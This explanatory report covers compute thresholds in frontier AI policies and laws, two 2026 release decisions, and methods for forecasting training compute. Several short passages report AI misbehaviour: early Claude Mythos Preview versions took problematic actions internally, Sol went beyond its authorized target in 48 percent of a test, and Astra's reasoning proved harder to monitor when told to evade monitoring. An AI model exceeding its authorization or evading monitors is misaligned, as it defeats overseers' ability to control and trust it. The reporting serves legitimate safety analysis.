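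Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger in a different form. Anthropic would carry out a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, meaning either "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in risk-relevant domains or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In 2023 Anthropic had suggested measuring effective compute by a model's loss in predicting text, but it now planned to use performance in areas such as coding and science. A model counted as a fourfold increase if it did as well as the older model would have done with four times the training compute, regardless of what the developer had changed. Anthropic described this method as an open research question, and it measured fine-tuning and similar improvements in calendar time because it had no better way.

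OpenAI replaced its own trigger for precautions in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers specific dangerous abilities, including biological, chemical and cyber ones, and applies to any new deployment that could plausibly reach one of its thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

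Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the July 2026 version does not require a test when compute grows by a set multiple. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed, but it gives no figure for "significantly".

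| Policy | What sets off testing or analysis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A fourfold jump in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Each doubling of effective compute during training |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of later improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A deployment that could plausibly reach an ability threshold |
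| Anthropic, February 2026 | A report every three to six months, and any "significantly more capable" release |

The rewrite also weakened the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could automate AI research until it can make a strong safety case, but only while it has a significant lead or its competitors have strong safeguards too. This resembles the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' race model that a developer will be only as cautious as its lead allows.

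Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute to illustrate the speed of progress. Anthropic treats a doubling of the usual rate of progress as one sign that AI has automated AI research. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it normally would in two.

### Two legal lines

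Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers normally know this before training ends, because they allocate compute for large runs well in advance. They must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities.

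California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Developers whose models exceed it must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their assessments of those risks. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before a large training run.

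Outside estimates put GPT-4's compute at twice the European threshold and Grok 4's at five times the Californian one. Neither law sets a higher threshold, so a model with ten times Grok 4's compute would face the same duties as Grok 4.

### How quickly a fixed line stops singling out the largest models

When California's compute threshold was first discussed, no known model had crossed it. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many more notable models will do so.

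| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median projection assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year until 2030, and that the number of notable models released each year grows by 18 percent. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the data centers they are already building and investment then levels off, but about 60 models still exceed the compute threshold.

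Most of them would be much smaller than the largest models of their time. In the median scenario, only 11 of the models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run. A regulator who wanted to watch those 11 closely would find them on a list with more than 200 older and smaller models.

Raising a compute threshold limits the number of models it covers only briefly. The first models above 10²⁷ FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10²⁶, and more than 100 exceed 10²⁷ by 2030. The first model above 10²⁸ appears in 2028 in the median scenario, 2027 in the aggressive one and 2029 in the conservative one. A threshold would have to rise about fivefold every year to keep pace with the largest training runs.

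The projections probably understate the number of models above a given compute threshold. Epoch AI counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, but a regulator might count every version. The projections also include only models notable enough for Epoch's database. For a threshold a hundred or a thousand times below the largest run, the full number could be four times higher.

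By mid-2025, little more than two years after GPT-4, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. Regulators depend on developers' own figures because outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds a threshold. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above California's higher threshold, but called the estimate speculative, so the true figure could be well below the threshold.

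### Mythos Preview: a restriction the policy didn't require

Two release decisions in 2026 depended on what a model could do, and no compute threshold is publicly known to have played a part in either. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. The partners maintain widely used software and could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

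The policy's formal thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking. The 2025 version listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, but set no threshold and required no safeguards. Anthropic therefore made its most consequential release decision of the spring by judgment, outside the system it had built for such decisions.

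Early signs during training suggested that the model was very capable, so for the first time Anthropic reviewed a model's behavior for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The model passed, but Anthropic later reported that early versions had taken a few problematic actions during internal use. A day-long review helps catch obvious faults but can easily miss rare ones.

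Anthropic could not determine from its tests how dangerous Mythos Preview was, because the model scored close to the maximum on many of the tests with clear right answers. The company had to rely more on noisy performance trends and the subjective impressions of staff. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but it was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

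### Astra: a critical model on general release

Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause fits the 2025 framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release.

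At the launch in September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert tests without the usual safeguards, the model used previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected web browsers. It also solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in SRE-Bench, which measures whether a model can figure out how a program works without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 55.9 percent.

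OpenAI nevertheless planned to give all paying ChatGPT users access within days, after starting with a limited set of organizations. Astra would review code for security and fix flaws but refuse more advanced work, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI planned to relax these limits in the following weeks through Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders. Automated monitors also check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorized, which sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

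Anthropic's restriction was safer, since a small group of known partners is easier to supervise than millions of customers. OpenAI's approach gave many more defenders at least some help, but it depends on the refusals and monitors working. The evidence on that is mixed. In a test with a difficult or impossible task and no production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But when OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

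### Compute or measured ability?

Compute is a convenient trigger for precautions because the developer chooses how much to use and knows months ahead roughly how many operations a run will take. It can therefore improve security and arrange outside testing before training begins. Developers can't predict the finished model's abilities nearly as well.

Compute thresholds miss models that reach the same abilities with less compute. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed GPT-4, yet its training compute was a third of the European threshold. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so a rule that applied only to record-breaking runs would have missed OpenAI's new flagship. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms improve between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. At those rates, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take a tenth as much after 17 months to four years. Training-compute thresholds also don't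 count the extra computation a reasoning model uses to answer each question.

Tests of a model's abilities address the danger directly, but they come later and can fail. A model may refuse a dangerous task that it could do, so Anthropic also tests versions without safety training. Even a clear result triggers no safeguards if the developer's policy has no threshold for that ability, and Anthropic's policy has none for hacking. A developer under commercial pressure may also be tempted to interpret an unclear result in its own favor.

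It is better for developers to use compute to decide when to test and the results to decide on safeguards, with a calendar deadline for retesting to account for improvements made after training. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this, and it required at least one test partway through a tenfold increase in effective compute. The company still tested several versions of Mythos Preview from different points in training, but it no longer promises a maximum gap between tests, so it could now complete a tenfold increase without testing partway and still comply with its policy.

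## How do forecasters state and check their uncertainty?

A developer or regulator that ties precautions to a given increase in scale needs to estimate when that increase will happen. Forecasters usually give a date and a range around it, but two ranges of the same width can cover very different sources of uncertainty. One may cover only the noise in past data, while another allows for the chance that growth stops. What the range covers depends largely on which of four common methods the forecaster used.

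| Method | Uncertainty it captures | Uncertainty it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | How precisely past data fix the growth rate | Whether growth will continue at that rate |
| Simulating the inputs | How money, chips and running time limit the result | How the inputs affect one another, and new ways of using the hardware |
| Writing a scenario | How one development could lead to the next | How likely the whole story is |
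| Asking people for probabilities | Any risk the forecasters think of | Mistakes they share, and often their reasons |

### One date, several ranges

Take the first training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so the target is a twentyfold increase. At fivefold growth a year, the time needed is

ln 20 ÷ ln 5 = 3.00 ÷ 1.61 = 1.86 years

which gives May 2027. The table changes one assumption at a time.

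| Growth per year | Compute of Grok 4 | First run of 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | as estimated | May 2027 |
| 6 times | as estimated | March 2027 |
| 4 times | as estimated | September 2027 |
| 2.5 times | as estimated | October 2028 |
| 5 times | three times the estimate | September 2026 |
| 5 times | a third of the estimate | January 2028 |

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for past growth is 4 to 6 times a year, which gives a range of only six months for the date in the table. The interval reflects how precisely the data determine the past growth rate, so it would be just as narrow if growth were about to stop. If growth slows to 2.5 times a year, in line with sales of AI computing power, the date is 17 months later.

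Suppose a forecaster sees a 70 percent chance that fivefold annual growth continues and a 30 percent chance that it slows to 2.5 times a year. The median date moves by only about a month, to June 2027, but the upper end of the 90 percent interval moves from September 2027 to October 2028. Reporting only the median would hide nearly all of the doubt about the trend.

The interval on the growth rate depends on how much history the forecaster uses. For notable AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022, it found 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. In the example, the second interval would correspond to dates from September 2026 to late 2032. The longer record gives a narrower interval, but relying on it assumes that the models of 2010 and those of 2024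 belong to the same trend.

An error in the starting point also matters more than the stated interval. If the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong by a factor of three, the date moves eight months earlier or later. Starting from a newer model doesn't help while its developer keeps the compute secret. Plausible totals for GPT-6 Astra range from 4 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so fivefold growth from September 2026 would give a date between March 2027 and September 2028.

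### A trend that broke

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an 11.5-fold increase each year. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) extended that trend and found that the largest model would have needed 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days of training compute by GPT-3's release in 2020, five and a half times what GPT-3 used. By the end of 2021, it would have needed just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

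On that trend, a model would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2022. The first known model to do so was Grok 3, three years later. If the trend had continued to July 2025, a model would have used about a thousand times Grok 4's compute.

OpenAI's choice of models probably explains part of the error. Using a broader set, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, or a doubling time of 5.6 months. That period includes the years OpenAI studied. Projections based on the two doubling times differ by a factor of about 120 after five years, even though the doubling times look similar.

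Lohn and Musser argued that OpenAI's compute trend could not last because nobody could pay for it. At Google's cloud prices, one petaFLOP/s-day cost about $450, so GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. A model that followed the trend would have cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021, more than the Apollo program's yearly budget (scaled to today's economy) by October 2024, and more than U.S. GDP by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027.

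The forecasters correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not broken already. Their broader conclusion, that progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, was less accurate. They thought that managing the traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They also suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to products such as Codex, its programming tool.

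OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later. By Epoch AI's estimate, it took just over half the compute that Lohn and Musser had calculated for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3. Growth did slow, from 11.5 times a year to about 5, which still allowed very large steps. Lohn and Musser predicted a slowdown without giving a new growth rate, so their forecast can look right or wrong depending on what the reader takes "slowdown" to mean.

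### Simulating the inputs

A simulation replaces the single growth rate with several quantities that a forecaster can study separately. Epoch AI used this method in May 2025 for its projection of how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. It calculates the largest training run as

training compute = cost of the hardware × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

In the median scenario, the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion in 2030. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the other inputs, each dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and the run lasts about six months, or 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The conservative scenario's $30 billion cluster gives 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the aggressive scenario's $1 trillion cluster gives 10³⁰.

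Forecasters can consider each input separately to see where better information would help most. Epoch AI's uncertainty about hardware and running time spans a factor of 3 to 10, while its investment scenarios differ by a factor of more than 30. Forecasters can also check a forecast against facts they didn't use to build the model. Epoch AI found that its projected training runs would together need an implausibly large amount of electricity in 2030, so it cut the largest cluster in the median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

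Epoch AI also compared its scenarios for the amount invested and the number of models near the frontier with forecasts by 13 of its staff. The scenarios roughly matched the average forecast. This gives some protection against an odd assumption, but colleagues who use the same data may make the same mistakes.

Each of Epoch AI's three scenarios has an 80 percent interval that covers only the inputs the scenarios share, such as hardware prices and running time. The interval leaves out the choice between scenarios, which moves the projected date of the first 10²⁸ FLOP run from 2027 to 2029. Epoch AI describes the outer scenarios as plausible extremes and assigns them no probabilities, so readers can't combine the three into one forecast.

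Epoch AI also tested its method by using data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four compute thresholds in 2024. Its predictions missed by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, they missed by 8.5 on average. But in these tests Epoch extended the average growth in training compute instead of calculating that growth from investment, so the results support the underlying trend but don't test most of the input model.

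A simulation's output may also differ from what its builders believe. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament with the inputs to another Epoch AI simulation, which estimates when AI will transform the world. The default inputs give a median date of 2036, but they extend historical trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff.

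### A scenario with numbers

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025, Agent-0, took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. A scenario this detailed can show how more chips lead to better models, which speed up research, and so on, but it is unlikely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all ten is 35 percent.

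Forecasters can still score the numbers one by one, because Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, published the calculations behind the scenario. He projected the world's stock of AI chips, estimated the leading company's share, and assumed how much of that share would go to training. For Agent-1, which OpenBrain trains from July 2025 to February 2026, the steps are:

18 million H100-equivalents × 9 percent × 40 percent ≈ 650,000

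At 30 percent of peak speed for eight months, that many chips perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20.2 million sold |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9 percent | about 8 percent (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) |
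| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, largest known) |

The first of the later estimates is Epoch AI's, which *Largest AI Data Center* reproduces. The second divides the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI by that total. So Dean's hardware forecasts were very accurate, but his forecasts of training runs were too high by factors of about two and eight, unless a developer has kept a much larger run secret.

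The error most likely came from Dean's expectation that the leading company would use 40 percent of its compute for training runs in 2025. Dean expected only 5 percent to go to research experiments. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests that experiments took a much larger share, although the two sources categorize the work differently. OpenAI had roughly as many chips as the scenario required but used them for other work.

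Dean labeled his sections on chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and his section on how companies use their chips "exploratory". He put the table of training runs in a section with the more confident label, even though the table depends on an assumption from the exploratory section. He does warn in his summary that the table's section depends heavily on the scenario's rapid progress.

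Other parts of the forecast cannot be checked yet. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain finishes a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP model in March 2027, which is nearly three times the compute that fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give. He also expects one company to use about a fifth of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had about that share, fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

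### Asking forecasters for a probability

A forecaster who gives a probability can account for things that are hard to put into a formula, such as a war or a rumor about a failed training run. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, opened *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which asks about a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 1, 2027. In the latest available consensus, from January 27, 2026, forecasters put the chance at 86 percent for an American entity and 56 percent for a non-American one, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The American figure was 81 percent in mid-December.

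Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2025, a year and a half before the deadline. The 14 percent chance of failure therefore seems large, but the question can fail in two ways. A developer must train the model, and somebody must then produce an acceptable figure for it:

chance of "yes" = chance of the run × chance that a figure appears if it happens

If the chance of the run were 97 percent and the chance of a figure 89 percent, the combined chance would be 86 percent. Readers can't tell from the consensus alone how the forecasters divided their doubt between the two.

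The 56 percent figure for non-American entities is harder to justify from public data. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2024. If the company's training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2028. A larger Chinese developer might be further along, but the forecasters would need evidence of that.

The platform uses the developer's stated figure for a model if there is one, and otherwise an estimate from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI stops making estimates, the administrators will consult experts or other research organizations. The model must be published by May 31, 2027, but the figure can come later. If it does, the platform dates the answer to the model's publication and ignores forecasts made after that date.

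Two of the rules could still produce an odd result. Epoch AI's confidence rating doesn't affect the outcome, so even a "speculative" estimate, which may be wrong by a factor of 30, can settle the question. The platform will also void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, published two months before the opening, used half that amount. If Epoch AI doubled its estimate, the forecasters would get no score.

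In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), 32 forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that the government would recognize before 2026 a model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, a month before Grok 3 passed that threshold by Epoch AI's estimate. The forecasters may have been right about the technology, but the question depended on the government's judgment.

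Small groups can also be badly wrong about scale. On the same page, 24 people forecast the gap in training compute in 2030 between the largest models from authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries. Their central estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range up to 2.7 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used nearly twice the top of that range in 2025, so for the forecast to be right, a developer in China, for example, would now have to train a model with almost as much compute as the largest American models.

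### Forecasts with a condition attached

Forecasters can also predict what would follow from the most uncertain event without predicting whether it will happen. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts how METR's *time horizon* would change if growth in compute slowed. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

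In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, it follows that

future growth of the horizon = past growth of the horizon × future growth of compute ÷ past growth of compute

Growth here means the logarithmic rate. If compute growth fell from 5 times a year to 2.5 times a year, the rate would fall from 1.61 to 0.92, and a horizon that doubled every 7 months would double every 12 months.

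Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from press-reported OpenAI spending projections up to 2030. In these projections, compute growth stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. With this slowdown, an AI model can complete half of all month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. If the required success rate is 80 percent, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

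Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share a training method. On logarithmic scales, a straight line fitted the relation between compute and time horizon fairly well, with a single slope explaining 91 percent of the variation within the families and benchmarks, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how each model's compute was divided between size and data raised the share to 95 percent. Two families provide little evidence, and the researchers don't consider it decisive.

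The model also assumes that experiments limit the search for better algorithms and that extra researchers, human or AI, don't help. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves itself ever faster on the same chips. If AI is already speeding up research, the delay should be shorter.

A forecast of this kind can fail because its compute projection is wrong or because its model linking compute to the time horizon is wrong. The 2033 date assumes that OpenAI's compute growth slows after 2028, so missing that date would not test the model if compute kept growing at the old rate. The model is wrong if compute slows as projected and the horizon still reaches a month in 2029. There is already some reason to doubt it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that her January prediction of the time horizon looked clearly too conservative by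 early March. If the horizon's growth has sped up without a matching rise in compute growth, the fixed ratio between them no longer holds.

People can also make conditional forecasts. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. METR asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. Respondents who disagree about whether AI will reach that level by then can still compare their forecasts of what would follow if it did.

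A forecast may be conditional on a political decision. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. The project could pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly two years ahead of schedule. That estimate is useful to someone planning for such a project, however likely the project is, but it shouldn't go into an ordinary timeline without a probability that the project will happen.

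### Two forecasts about OpenAI and its rivals

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest training run makes this almost certainly right, although "largest" could refer to the number of chips rather than compute. Checking the forecast doesn't require the missing compute totals, because it only compares two models. Epoch AI didn't give a number for "probably", so readers can't tell from the result whether it was as confident as it should have been.

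Josh You's forecast from the same autumn is much harder to score. He told Transformer that he expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. The forecast was bold because it implied a delay of at least a year relative to the fivefold trend. Astra may have proved it wrong. At 40 percent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 Blackwell chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long Astra's training run lasted. The only compute figure for Claude Mythos Preview is an outsider's guess of exactly 10²⁷ FLOP.

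Even a published total might not settle You's forecast, because his forecast was about pretraining and the total could include a long reinforcement learning stage. It is also unclear whether a run counts when it ends or when the public learns of it. You's forecast and the RAND consensus differ in tone but are compatible, since a run that produced a model between January and May 2027 would satisfy both.

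### Making forecasts checkable

Jones regretted that his 2020 forecast was not more concrete. Later cases suggest that a concrete forecast should name the quantity, the threshold, the deadline and who will decide the outcome. For training compute, it should also specify whether reinforcement learning counts and whether a small model's total includes compute from the larger model that wrote its training text. The RAND question has most of these elements, including a fallback if the main source disappears, but it leaves the last two points to whoever makes the estimate.

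A forecaster should give separate probabilities that an event will happen and that it will be disclosed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a 14 percent chance of "no" reflects an expectation of slower growth or only of secrecy, and a correct answer earns the same score either way. A forecaster who extends a trend should also give the probability that the trend will break and the growth rate if it does, in addition to an interval for the slope.

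Some quantities are easier to check than training compute. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its chips, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Forecasters could predict the figure for the end of 2026, which would be about 5.7 gigawatts if it triples again, and expect to find out whether they were right. Such forecasts are less relevant, though, because a forecaster can correctly predict a company's chip capacity and still be wrong about what it trains on those chips, as Dean's scenario showed.

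Forecasts are most useful when forecasters revisit them. The AI Futures Project intends to revise its timelines regularly, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates and changes to the model and the evidence behind it. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence went back to ten qualitative predictions five months before they were due. She had decided that one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had already proved wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

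A single result is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. An 86 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.02 if the event happens and 0.74 if it doesn't, where lower is better. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will get the worse score on about one in seven such forecasts. Judging calibration takes dozens of forecasts with clear answers, and frontier training runs are too rare to provide them quickly. Forecasters can build a record sooner by adding questions about chip sales, data centers and benchmark scores.

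Developers could help without revealing how they train their models or publishing an exact compute total. Stating whether a model used more than 10²⁷ FLOP would settle the RAND question, and a second statement about pretraining alone would probably settle You's question.
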